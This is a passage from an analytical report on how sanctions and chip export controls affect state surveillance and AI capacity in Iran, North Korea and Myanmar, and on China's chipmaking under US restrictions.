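Phones give the state another means of control. To deliver calls, a mobile network must track which mast each phone is using, so police can follow a phone through the operator's records without AI. In October 2022 The Intercept published leaked documents on SIAM, a system designed to let Iran's telecoms regulator locate phones and force them onto slow 2G connections. Researchers at Citizen Lab in Toronto found detailed plans to connect one mobile operator to such a system but could not confirm that the operator had carried them out. UN News (2025)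 reports that the authorities have also closed Instagram accounts and confiscated SIM cards, particularly those of human rights defenders.

In an emergency, Iran's government can disconnect almost everyone from the global internet. It did this to most of the country for about a week during protests in November 2019, and again in June 2025 and January 2026. International traffic passes through a few state-controlled gateways, while a separate domestic network keeps some banks and government services running. Shutdowns do great economic damage but don't require imported AI chips.

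Chinese companies have supplied some of Iran's surveillance equipment. Reuters reported in 2012 that ZTE had sold Iran's main telecoms company a system that could monitor telephone and internet traffic. In December 2022 the United States restricted exports to the camera maker Tiandy, partly because the company had helped the Revolutionary Guards obtain American goods. Western restrictions therefore limit Iran's supply of cameras only to the extent that Chinese suppliers comply with them.

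When protesters do gather, Iran has not needed machines to suppress them, because enough people have been willing to do it. *Iranian Students Chant Anti-Government Slogans, Clash With Security Forces In Tehran* describes students outside Sharif University facing the Basij, a volunteer paramilitary force that has often helped suppress protests.

### North Korean AI on ordinary processors

North Korean researchers have to work with modest hardware. Laboratories at Kim Il Sung University, one of the country's best, use Nvidia GTX 980 graphics cards, according to Daily NK, a news outlet in Seoul with sources inside the country. Nvidia launched that card for video games in 2014. According to a passage quoted in the same article, few North Korean computers have graphics processors and installing them costs too much, so researchers need recognition software that can run on ordinary processors.

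One of their solutions reads car number plates. *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (Williams and Slavney, 2024) reports that in 2020 a team at the university could read a plate in about 70 milliseconds with 96.1 percent accuracy. The team traded some accuracy for speed, since an older method reached 96.8 percent but took about 300 milliseconds. This is one of the few published cases in which a shortage of chips visibly shaped a working surveillance tool.

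The evidence about newer hardware is weaker. According to the Human Rights Foundation, South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy inferred from university publications that North Korea probably had working face recognition, voice analysis and visual tracking. Particle News' *South Korean Report* cites the institute's finding that researchers had used Nvidia "RTX 2700" cards. Nvidia sold no RTX 2700, so this is probably an error for the RTX 2070, a gaming card. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* describes shipments of processors, memory and graphics cards by North Korean trading companies, but it relies on one unnamed source and gives no count of accelerators.

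Scientific papers show what researchers have tried but not what the police use. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) warns that secrecy and isolation make the country's abilities extremely hard to judge. Exhibitions are no better evidence, because developers there want to impress. In 2016 Kim Il Sung University advertised face recognition with 99.8 percent accuracy, but that figure means little without the rate of false matches.

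In October 2026 the university and a Pyongyang software company exhibited the country's first known AI chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom. It answers questions about science and technology, and an on-screen warning tells users not to ask about politics. A separate program appears to screen questions before they reach the model. Analysts at 38 North think the model is probably a foreign open-weight one, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026). If so, one of the world's most heavily sanctioned states obtained a modern language model by copying files. Its developers have not disclosed the hardware, but a small model needs only one or two good graphics cards. The analysts add that a lack of large data centres could keep the country from using the most advanced models widely.

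### Phones that watch their owners

North Korea does much of its digital surveillance on the phones themselves. Fortune (2025) describes a phone that takes a screenshot every five minutes and replaces the Korean word for South Korea with "puppet state". The Israeli news site Ynet (2026), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that phones also block forbidden files and record what their owners do. The phones' own processors do all this, and security agents can stop people in the street to inspect their phones.

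Isolation makes such controls easier to enforce. The state runs both mobile networks, keeps nearly everyone on a domestic intranet, and allows only phones on an approved list to use its Wi-Fi service. A government would find it much harder to control people this way if they could buy any phone and install foreign messaging apps.

Electronic payments may soon produce another stream of records. Williams (2026), in *More Than Smartphones*, counts eight payment systems, and recent visitors to Pyongyang saw even vegetable sellers accepting them. The state could use an ordinary database to search these records for unusual spending. But visitors see little of the countryside, and there is no evidence of how the security services use the data.

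### Cameras, electricity and informers

North Korea imported at least 100,000 surveillance cameras from China between 2009 and 2012, according to Chinese customs data in a South Korean report cited by Williams and Slavney. In about 2020, after the UN had banned such sales, the government reportedly spent 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) on Chinese cameras for smuggling hotspots on the border. Traffic cameras spread from five junctions in Pyongyang in 2014 to at least 42 by the end of 2019.

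Williams and Slavney found no sign of a nationwide surveillance system like China's in North Korea. They studied state television and satellite images, interviewed 40 people who had escaped and surveyed 100 who still lived in the country. About half of those surveyed had seen surveillance cameras. Neither group was a random sample, most of the escapees had left before 2020, and state television tends to show good schools in big cities. The evidence is enough to show that cameras are spreading, but not how many there are.

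A shortage of accelerators is only a small part of what limits the network. Under the assumptions used for Moscow's cameras, one GTX 980 working at 30 percent of its peak speed could handle face recognition for about 20 cameras, so a school or factory could run its own system on a single old gaming card. Williams and Slavney note that many North Korean systems seem to run on computers close to the cameras. Face recognition for all 100,000 imported cameras would need about 5,000 GTX 980s, or 25 H100s.

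These cards would use less than a megawatt, but they and the cameras need power at all hours. Some people from rural towns said they had received electricity on only a few days a year. The old 3G network probably could not carry video from so many places either, though North Korea began installing 4G in late 2023. The country is also short of foreign currency, partly because of sanctions.

People do most of the surveillance in North Korea. By some estimates, one North Korean in 20, or about 1.3 million people, belongs to the surveillance system. Each neighbourhood group of 20 to 40 households has a leader who looks out for strangers and changes of routine. By comparison, under the initial plans for the country's 3G network in 2008, the state would have been able to monitor 300 phone calls at once. It may have expanded that capacity since, but its informers can also hear conversations held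 in person.

Unlike cameras, informers and guards take bribes. A former soldier told Williams and Slavney that he and his colleagues checked travellers' papers in front of the camera, then led them to a blind spot to collect the money. Cameras at the border and in warehouses seem intended partly to watch the guards, since the regime cannot fully trust the people who work for it.

### How the two states differ

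Trade and population figures in this table come from official statistics and South Korea's trade agency, and are approximate.

| | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 90 million | 26 million |
| Recorded trade | $130 billion in the year to March 2025, without oil | $2.7 billion in 2024 |
| Trade per person | $1,400 | $100 |
| Known computing | Simorgh and a GPU farm of unknown size | University laboratories with gaming cards |
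| Suppliers of equipment | Grey markets and China | Almost entirely China |
| Technical workforce | Large, but many specialists emigrate | Small and skilled, and few can leave |
| Control by people | Police, Basij and vetted app users | Informers in every neighbourhood and workplace |

Iran's trade per person is about 14 times North Korea's, and a large flow of legal goods gives smugglers more places to hide a few servers. Iran also has more researchers. It ranks 15th in the world for AI publications in one index that The National cites, although few of its researchers' ideas reach the market.

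North Korea keeps its engineers but restricts what they can learn. A team from Kim Chaek University of Technology came eighth in the world's leading student programming contest in 2019. Yet researchers need official permission to use the internet, and one user said that the screen froze every five minutes until a librarian unlocked it with a fingerprint. North Korea's own government imposed this restriction, and evidently values control over information more than faster research.

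Foreign patrons do not appear to have brought either country close to advanced AI. WORLD's *Report says North Korea’s artificial intelligence capabilities pose threat to region* says that North Korean researchers have cooperated with Chinese scientists. North Korea's 2024 agreement with Russia covers AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. But Russia has trouble importing accelerators even for itself. China has sold both countries cameras and telecoms equipment, but there is no public evidence that it has supplied accelerators in bulk to either.

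### Did sanctions keep them from advanced AI?

Sanctions have clearly helped limit AI development in Iran and North Korea. They tripled the price of chips in Iran, cut off access to foreign cloud services and left North Korean researchers writing software for computers without graphics processors. No published evidence suggests that either state has the thousands of modern accelerators needed to train a leading model.

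However, almost no other country can train one either. The fair comparison is with what Iran and North Korea would have had without sanctions. Iran has energy, universities and a large economy, so it could plausibly have rented foreign computing power and attracted investors for its own data centres. North Korea would still have had a failing power grid and a government that fears the internet, so lifting chip controls alone would probably have changed much less there.

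The estimate of 640 accelerators also shows that this shortage need not affect policing much. If Iran really had that many H100s and used them all for face recognition, it could process video from about nine times as many cameras as Moscow has.

### Staying in power without it

Neither government has so far needed advanced AI to survive. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and the Islamic Republic dates from 1979. Useful face recognition arrived only in the 2010s. Both states relied on armed men, informers, censorship and harsh punishment long before they had many computers. Iran has executed ten men in connection with its 2022 protests, according to UN News.

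But both regimes are buying cameras and developing recognition software, which suggests that they think human control is not enough. Their survival so far also does not prove that the old methods will keep working. A regime that lost the loyalty of its police might need machines it had previously done without.

New rulers could not easily copy this way of governing. North Korea built its informer network over several generations, and Iran's Basij militia has existed since the early years of the Islamic Republic. A small group that has just seized power may have no comparable network or militia, so a shortage of computing power could hurt it far more than it hurts Iran or North Korea.

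### Why survival does not prove that sanctions failed

Sanctions can make a regime's fall more likely and still leave most regimes standing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government has a 1 percent chance of falling each year without sanctions and a 2 percent chance with them. Its chance of surviving for 20 years is then:

- without sanctions, 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent;
- with sanctions, 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent.

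In this example, sanctions double the yearly risk, yet two out of three sanctioned regimes are still in power after 20 years. The chance that two regimes both survive that long is about 45 percent with sanctions and 67 percent without them. Seeing both survive is therefore only weak evidence that sanctions had no effect on the risk.

Iran and North Korea are also a biased sample, because only governments that survive can spend decades under sanctions. A fair test would include sanctioned governments that fell, and would compare all the sanctioned governments with similar ones that faced no sanctions.

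Sanctions may even help rulers in some ways. Scarcity gives officials control over who receives imported goods, and North Korea's isolation made its closed phone network easier to maintain. Two countries are too few to show whether sanctions help or hurt a regime's survival overall. The evidence that sanctions raised prices, reduced the supply of accelerators and slowed research is much stronger than the evidence on whether they brought either regime closer to falling.

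## Myanmar after the 2021 coup: a new regime under sanctions

Myanmar after the coup is the closest real case to a new regime that has to consolidate power while other states restrict its supplies. The United States announced its first sanctions against the generals ten days after they took power, when they did not yet control the streets, the civil service or the mobile networks. Iran and North Korea, by contrast, had been under sanctions for decades before they bought face-recognition cameras. Myanmar is still an imperfect example of a new regime, because the army had run the country for most of the previous six decades and already owned fighter jets, arms factories and large companies.

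### From the coup to the elections

The army ousted the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi on 1 February 2021 and killed more than 500 people in the following months as it crushed mass protests. The United States, Britain, Canada and the European Union imposed sanctions on generals in February and March. The United States also restricted exports to Myanmar's ministries of defence and home affairs.

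The killings turned the protests into a war. Young people took up arms, often alongside ethnic groups that had fought the army for decades, according to *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026), a study for the London School of Economics. By mid-2023 the army had failed to break the revolt in two dry-season offensives. On 27 October 2023 three ethnic armies near the Chinese border launched a joint attack, Operation 1027, and over the first eight months of 2024 resistance groups seized nearly a hundred towns. A BBC study cited by RSIS, a Singapore research institute, found that the army fully controlled only 21 percent of the country's territory by late 2024. The army still held the economic heartland and most of the population, according to an assessment quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations.

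Two changes in 2024 helped the army recover. It began conscripting young people in February. China, which had dealt with both sides, also began backing the generals because it feared they would collapse. By August 2025 the army had retaken several towns and highways, but it had not regained most of what it had lost.

The junta then held elections in three stages between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. Only parties it approved could stand, and voting took place only in areas it controlled, according to Asia Sentinel's *No Letup in Myanmar's Brutal Civil War*. The coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, became president in April, and the army went back on the offensive, as Arab News' *Myanmar army shifts to offense as resistance weakens in bloody civil war* reports.

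The United States was already loosening its sanctions. It removed several people and a company from its blacklist in July 2025, and in October 2026 it removed the daughter of a sanctioned fuel importer, according to AsiaOne's *US lifts sanctions on daughter of Myanmar military-linked businessman* (2026). By then the two governments were holding direct talks. Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar regime leader says in talks with 'adversary' US* (2026) links the change to American interest in Myanmar's rare earths, although insurgents hold the most valuable mines, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Trump wants Myanmar's rare earths. He's talking to the wrong people* (2026). Britain, which had imposed sanctions together with the United States after the coup, was still adding names in late November, according to Mr. Sanctions' *OFSI updates its Myanmar and Global Human Rights and International Humanitarian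 Law* (2026).

### The phone networks

The junta inherited some of its surveillance equipment and bought the rest during the war.

| System | Supplier | In use |
|---|---|---|
| City cameras with face recognition | Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua of China | From December 2020 |
| Call interception | Cognyte of Israel, among others | Installation planned in 2020; start date unclear |
| Phone location tracking | CEIEC, a Chinese state company | Date not public |
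| Internet filtering | Geedge Networks of China | Pilot in 2022; 13 operators by 2024 |
| Identity checks on travellers | Unconfirmed; reports name Russia or Huawei | From March 2024 |
| Drones | China, Russia, Iran and local workshops | In large numbers from mid-2024 |

Several of these purchases began under the elected government. Western companies had seen its years in office as a legal and political opening to sell to Myanmar, according to a 2021 investigation carried by Firstpost. The army later took over what these companies had delivered, and export bans could not reverse those deliveries.

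An interception gateway sits inside a phone company's network and sends copies of calls to a government monitoring centre as people speak. According to *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), a report that the activist group Justice For Myanmar based partly on leaked documents, the state operator Myanma Posts and Telecommunications (MPT) worked with Cognyte on one in 2020. After the coup, the junta pressed private operators to switch on similar equipment and barred their senior executives from leaving the country, as Coconuts' *Myanmar junta bars telecom execs from leaving country* reported.

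Telenor, a Norwegian company that owned one of Myanmar's four national networks, announced in June 2021 that it would sell the network. It later explained that switching on the equipment would have breached European sanctions. In January 2022 the junta approved a joint purchase by the Lebanese M1 Group and Shwe Byain Phyu, a conglomerate with military links, according to Global Voices (2022). The United States did not sanction Shwe Byain Phyu until January 2024. Ooredoo of Qatar agreed to sell its network in September 2022 and left Myanmar in May 2024.

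These departures probably helped the junta. Telenor and Ooredoo sold working networks, including masts and customer records, to buyers with less reason to refuse the army's orders, whereas customers of Microsoft and Amazon in Russia lost a service when those companies withdrew. Documents obtained by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK indicate that Telenor had already given the junta data on 1,300 customers or blocked their phones, Justice For Myanmar reports. A sanctions rule that forbids a company to run surveillance equipment may therefore backfire unless it also covers the sale of the network.

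### Geedge Networks and the national firewall

Geedge Networks is a Chinese company founded in 2018. Its chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is widely known as the father of China's "Great Firewall", the system that blocks foreign websites there. Justice For Myanmar examined the company's leaked internal files with Amnesty International, the research group InterSecLab and several news organisations. The files show in unusual detail how a sanctioned regime acquired this kind of blocking system.

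The files indicate that the filtering works in roughly four steps:

1. In an internet provider's data centre, a device taps the optical fibre and copies the traffic passing through it.
2. Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, inspects the data packets and works out which website or app each connection belongs to. It can often do this for encrypted traffic too, because the addresses, sizes and timing of the packets differ from one app to another.
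3. The gateway applies rules set at command centres in Yangon and the capital, Naypyidaw. Geedge gave the junta a list of 55 apps to block first, including the messaging app Signal and popular virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get round censorship.
4. Other servers store records of the traffic, which officials can link to an individual subscriber and to the phone mast that the subscriber is using.

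Geedge advertises that it can also decrypt some traffic. Decryption normally requires the user's device to trust a false security certificate, so the records of who connected to what are probably more useful to the police than the content of the traffic.

Geedge began a pilot in Myanmar in June 2022, 16 months after the coup, and ran it until November. Six operators were taking part that year and at least 13 by 2024, with equipment in 26 data centres. Users noticed widespread VPN blocking at the end of May 2024. The internet provider Frontiir, which has received British, Norwegian and Danish development money, denied having the equipment, but InterSecLab and Justice For Myanmar concluded from the files that the denial was false.

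Western financial sanctions did not stop the project. A 2023 draft contract for a "secure web gateway" named Myanma Foreign Trade Bank as the channel for the purchase. The United States sanctioned that bank in June 2023, but installation continued into 2024. The parties may have paid through another bank or in another currency, which would have caused delays or added fees without preventing them from getting the system.

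The junta depends more on Geedge than on any Western company. VPN makers keep changing how their traffic looks, so a filter without updates gradually stops recognising it. Geedge's offer included three years of free monthly updates, visiting technicians and express delivery of spare parts. After that, the ministry was expected to pay for further support, including two engineers stationed in Myanmar. If the three years began with the 2022 pilot, they ended in 2025. Geedge could let the filter become less effective by withdrawing its staff, though neither the company nor Beijing has shown any wish to do so.

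Western suppliers have much less leverage. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), InterSecLab found that Geedge used Sentinel HASP, a Western-owned program that protects software licences. A software company can replace such a tool. The files describe traffic-processing boxes, servers and network switches, none identified as an AI accelerator, so the limits on China's own supply of advanced chips hardly matter here.

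The army tends to shut off the internet altogether in areas where its hold is weak. BNI's *Military Junta Increasingly Uses Surveillance Technology to Suppress Controlled States and Regions* cites a count of up to 357 shutdowns in such areas since the coup. Close monitoring is more common where the army has firm control.

### Cameras and identity checks

Naypyidaw's camera system began operating on 14 December 2020, seven weeks before the coup, with 335 Huawei cameras that could recognise faces and number plates, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Yangon had around 3,000 cameras before 2021. Fulcrum's *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism* reports that local companies imported and installed more Chinese equipment after the coup, and that police arrested protesters after matching their faces to camera footage.

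Myanmar's camera network needed hardly any accelerators, because it was tiny compared with Moscow's and the Naypyidaw cameras came with their own recognition technology. The junta put more effort into identity records than into cameras. In 2022 the immigration ministry began typing the country's paper identity files into a national database, and by late 2023 it claimed that the database held 52 million files. The Person Scrutinisation and Monitoring System (PSMS) lets officials at checkpoints and hotels compare travellers with this database and a list of wanted people. Human Rights Myanmar says the system was deployed in March 2024 and combines AI, digital identity cards and face recognition. It cites the military's claim that the system led to 1,657 arrests between 7 March and 21 May 2025.

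Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) cites sources who said that, in practice, officials were typing travellers' details into a tablet and checking them by hand against the database. Like Iran's number-plate checks, this method needs only an ordinary computer.

Even so, the claimed arrests amount to about 22 a day, compared with eight or nine a day for Moscow's cameras if Sobyanin's total since 2021 is right. No independent source has confirmed either government's figure, and the two may count different kinds of arrest. But at a roadblock every traveller has to stop and show a document, and checking it takes far less technology than picking a face out of a crowd.

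Bad data limited the system more than any shortage of chips did. An immigration officer told Frontier Myanmar that staff often had to guess what the old forms said. The 2024 census, which was supposed to improve the records, counted about 32 million people and missed roughly 20 million. According to Frontier Myanmar, Western donors had paid about 80 percent of the $74 million cost of the previous census, in 2014, and supplied experts and software. The loss of this support may have hurt the new count, but the army also could not safely send census-takers into large parts of the country.

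Corruption was another weakness in the surveillance system. Brokers with official contacts charged about $16 to check whether a customer was on the wanted list. Mon News' *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* (2025) describes officials using the scanners to extort travellers. By early 2026 the separate databases and camera networks were still not fully integrated, according to a security industry source cited by Fulcrum, and the authorities concentrated on about 50,000 known opponents.

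### Drones on both sides

The resistance used drones effectively before the army did. Its fighters bought Chinese crop-spraying drones and adapted them to drop mortar rounds. Arnold cites an estimate that they probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs on army positions during Operation 1027. The army had bought a few large military drones from China but relied mainly on jets.

After those defeats, the army copied its enemies and bought 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones from China in mid-2024. It set up a drone directorate that July, with Chinese and Russian help. At the $3,000 to $6,250 that resistance groups paid per drone, the purchase would have cost $6 million to $19 million, less than a modern fighter jet. *The war from the sky* (2025), by ACLED, a research group that records conflicts, lists Chinese and Russian models in the army's fleet, as well as a home-made attack drone of styrofoam and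 plastic sheeting. ACLED counted more than 570 drone strikes by the military by May 2025.

In late 2024, at the junta's request, China clamped down on drones and parts crossing the border to resistance groups. The price of a farm drone had roughly doubled since 2023, and resistance groups carried out fewer drone strikes. ACLED attributes the price rise partly to inflation and a weaker currency, and the fall in strikes partly to better jammers. Still, this cutoff of supplies to the resistance was probably the most effective of the war. China could enforce it because it made most of the parts and controlled one of the main supply routes, but no Western government had either advantage over the junta.

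### What slowed the junta

Armed resistance did the most damage to the junta. Resistance forces captured towns, border crossings and garrisons, and the junta could not use its police databases in towns the police had fled. The fighting also killed or exhausted the soldiers the junta needed to hold its remaining territory.

The army also ran short of people. It had 400,000 troops before the war and about 134,000 in 2025, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies estimate cited by DVB, a Myanmar broadcaster. Arnold puts the prewar force at 350,000. The army drafted 70,000 to 80,000 recruits in response. Drones partly made up for the shortage, but they could not occupy villages or search cars. Doctors, teachers and officials had also walked out after the coup in a mass strike, the Civil Disobedience Movement. The junta could not replace them with machines, so it used its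 databases to search for them.

Aviation fuel is the clearest test of sanctions, because several governments tried to stop the supply. Britain, Canada and the European Union had restricted it by early 2023, and in August 2023 the United States threatened sanctions against anyone in Myanmar's jet fuel trade. Amnesty International's *Jet fuel used in deadly air strikes flowing in on 'ghost ships'* (2026) describes tankers with suspected links to Iran that now make the deliveries. Myanmar imported more than 109,000 tonnes of aviation fuel in 2025, 69 percent more than in 2024 and the most since the coup, according to The Star's *Myanmar uses 'ghost ships' to import aviation fuel for deadly air attacks* (2026).

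A partial fuel shortage might not have grounded the bombers anyway, because a government that controls the depots can ration civilian airlines first. ACLED recorded 1,134 airstrikes in the first five months of 2025, or about 2,700 a year. If each strike took four flights and each flight burned three tonnes of fuel, a year's strikes would have used about 33,000 tonnes, or 30 percent of the year's imports. These assumptions are illustrative, and transport flights and training use fuel too.

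Money was a more serious constraint. According to ACLED, the army turned to cheaper drones partly because it was short of foreign currency for jet fuel. In October 2026 the new parliament approved borrowing from the central bank, according to Frontier Myanmar's *US lifts sanctions* (2026), while forecasters expected inflation above 30 percent for the year. Sanctions on banks and on the state oil and gas company contributed to these problems, but so did the war, the loss of border trade and the departure of investors after the coup.

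The best sign that financial pressure reduced military supplies comes from *Banking on the Death Trade* (2024), a report by Tom Andrews, then the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar. He reported that the junta's purchases of weapons and related goods through the formal banking system fell by a third, from $377 million to $253 million, in the year to March 2024. Sales by companies in Singapore dropped by about 90 percent after its government investigated them, though companies in Thailand made up part of the loss by more than doubling their sales. Singapore had imposed no broad sanctions on Myanmar, but it enforced its own policy against arms sales, and many of the payments passed through Singapore.

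There is little public evidence that a lack of foreign parts kept the army's aircraft or surveillance systems out of action. Chinese state companies continued to maintain and overhaul its weapons. Yangon has also had long power cuts for years because of ageing plants, damaged lines and a lack of dollars for imported gas. Cameras and phone masts fail when their backup power runs out, but nobody has published figures on how often that happened.

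The timing also suggests that sanctions were not decisive. The army suffered its worst losses when its enemies coordinated their attacks, and it recovered when it gained conscripts and Chinese support, even though most sanctions remained in force. Sanctions may have left the army poorer and so more vulnerable in late 2023, which would be consistent with Andrews's figures. Sanctions do not seem to have been decisive for the surveillance programme either. Its supplier was China, which had more than a year between the coup and the Geedge pilot to intervene and did not.

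### Research on sanctions and the survival of rulers

Nikolay Marinov (2005) tested whether sanctions shorten a ruler's time in power in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, using yearly data on leaders in more than 100 countries, mostly from the second half of the twentieth century. He compared years with and without sanctions in the same country, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as geography. Sanctions made a leader roughly 28 percent more likely to lose office in the following year. If the yearly risk is 10 percent without sanctions, it rises to 12.8 percent with them, and the chance of staying in office for five years falls from 59 to 50 percent.

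In *Dealing with Tyranny*, Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright (2010) studied authoritarian rulers between 1960 and 1997 and found that sanctions made personal dictators, who depend on foreign money to reward their supporters, more likely to fall. Sanctions had little effect on military and single-party regimes, because these governments tended to raise more tax and spend more on repression and on buying support. Myanmar's junta is a military regime, one of the types that sanctions seldom destabilised.

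Both studies include leaders who had been in power for many years. *Even Generals Need Friends* (2018), by Clayton Thyne, Jonathan Powell and colleagues, is closer to Myanmar's case because it examines regimes that took power in coups. It links hostile reactions from abroad to shorter survival, but those reactions include public condemnation as well as sanctions, so the result does not isolate the effect of cutting off money or goods.

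All this research has to deal with the fact that governments do not impose sanctions at random. Suppose that sanctions have no effect at all, that shaky regimes have a 20 percent chance of falling each year and that solid ones have a 5 percent chance. If foreign governments sanction 80 out of 100 shaky regimes and 20 out of 100 solid ones, then:

- among the 100 sanctioned regimes, 80 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.05 = 17 fall in a year;
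- among the 100 others, 20 × 0.20 + 80 × 0.05 = 8 fall.

Sanctions would appear to double the risk even if they had no effect. The opposite bias is also possible. If governments spare a weak regime that hosts one of their military bases and punish a strong one that already trades with their rivals, sanctions would look useless even if they worked.

Comparing a country with itself does not fully solve the problem, because sanctions often begin in the same year as the crisis that threatens the ruler. Escribà-Folch and Wright first estimated how likely each ruler was to face sanctions and then corrected for it. That method works well only if researchers can find something that affects the decision to impose sanctions but not the ruler's survival, which is rare. Much of the data also predates China's ability to replace most Western suppliers.

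The Council on Foreign Relations guide *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* concludes from past research that targeted sanctions generally work better than broad embargoes. It adds that freezing coup leaders' foreign assets gives little leverage in most coup-prone countries, because the leaders rarely have such assets. It advises American officials to isolate coup leaders before they consolidate power and negotiate with them afterwards. Sanctions may be too slow to isolate them in time. A coup attempt by soldiers in Benin in 2025 collapsed within hours because the president escaped, loyal troops held the key institutions and Nigeria bombed the plotters' positions.

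## China: making chips under export controls

Russia, Iran, North Korea and Myanmar turned to China for equipment that Western companies would no longer sell them. But the United States also restricts chip sales to China, the only one of the five countries whose industry attempts nearly every step of accelerator production. Its results indicate how far a state can get by supplying itself, and how much a weaker regime could hope to buy from China.

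### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for sales of the best accelerators to China, which in practice it refused to grant. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to calculate as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchange data more slowly, which kept them under the data-exchange limit.

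A year later the department dropped the test of data links, which put the A800 and H800 out of reach. Since then its main measure has been total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion, for a TPP of about 2,400. This made it a poor chip for training, but it was good for inference, or running a finished model, because its memory is faster than the H100's and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for that work.

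| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the A100, the H100 and advanced chipmaking equipment, and barred Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories |
| October 2023 | Extended the controls to the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | Restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | Announced worldwide caps on chip exports and stricter checks on foundries' customers |
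| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 |
| May 2025 | Said it would not enforce the worldwide caps |
| July–August 2025 | Allowed the H20 again, in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allowed the much faster H200 case by case, in return for 25 percent |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The United States banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again about three months later. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in the chip, and they later discouraged companies from buying it. The Chinese government therefore caused some of the shortfall in Nvidia's Chinese sales since then, partly to create a market for Huawei.

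The November 2026 rule covers rented computing. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had been training their models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, on chips they could not import. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Sellers also need licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

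"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or very roughly 200 of Nvidia's newer B300s. That is far too few to train a leading model but more than the most cautious estimate of what Moscow's face-recognition network needs, so the rule restrains Chinese AI laboratories much more than it would a foreign police force. The rule could affect the planned Kazakh hub, with up to 2,400 B300s, if Sberbank or Yandex wanted to rent more than a small part of it. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

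Congress may tighten the rules again. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed stronger chip restrictions on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the bills would bar sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

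### Printing fine patterns with old light

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has not allowed it. The handicap follows from optics. The width of the narrowest line that a machine can print in a dense pattern, in one exposure, is roughly

*k* × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and *k* is about 0.3 in a well-run factory. The best machines in China use light of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, which gives about 43 nanometres. Ordinary EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12.

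SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes Huawei's accelerators on a process it calls 7-nanometre. The chips' densest layers need lines about 20 nanometres wide, which SMIC produces by splitting each layer's pattern between two or more exposures. Every extra exposure takes machine time, and the patterns have to line up to within a few nanometres. Each new generation of chips needs more exposures, so costs and errors increase.

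China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to large-scale production, though the Chinese project could be quicker because it is following ASML and has hired some of its former engineers.

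### Why large chips fail more often

A factory's yield is the share of its chips that work. If defects fall at random on a wafer, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, the probability that a chip of *A* square centimetres has no defects is e^(−*A* × *D*). The processor die, or piece of silicon, in a recent Huawei accelerator covers about 6.7 square centimetres, so its yield is 20 percent with 0.24 defects per square centimetre and 39 percent with 0.14.

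Those figures match a Financial Times report from February 2025 that Huawei's yield had risen to nearly 40 percent from about 20 percent a year earlier. For a phone processor of about one square centimetre, the same formula gives a yield of 87 percent on the better of those two production lines, which explains why SMIC could supply Huawei's phones before it could supply many data centres.

Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses two large dies, and a standard wafer has room for about 80 of them. One wafer yields about eight accelerators if 20 percent of the dies work, and 16 if 40 percent do. Doubling the share of working dies raises output as much as adding a second set of machines, and no export control can prevent SMIC's engineers from learning by practice.

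### Memory and machine parts

High-bandwidth memory has probably become a tighter limit than the processors. Huawei built up a large stock of Korean memory before the American restrictions of December 2024. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found Samsung and SK Hynix memory in 910Cs in 2025. That September, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the stock was running out and that the Chinese maker CXMT might produce about two million memory stacks in 2026. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so two million would supply 250,000 accelerators, however many processors SMIC made.

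Huawei has since designed its own memory, and its September 2025 roadmap included two new accelerators that use it, both due in 2026. The first was to have half the 910C's memory speed, which suggests that Huawei accepted slower memory to depend less on foreign parts.

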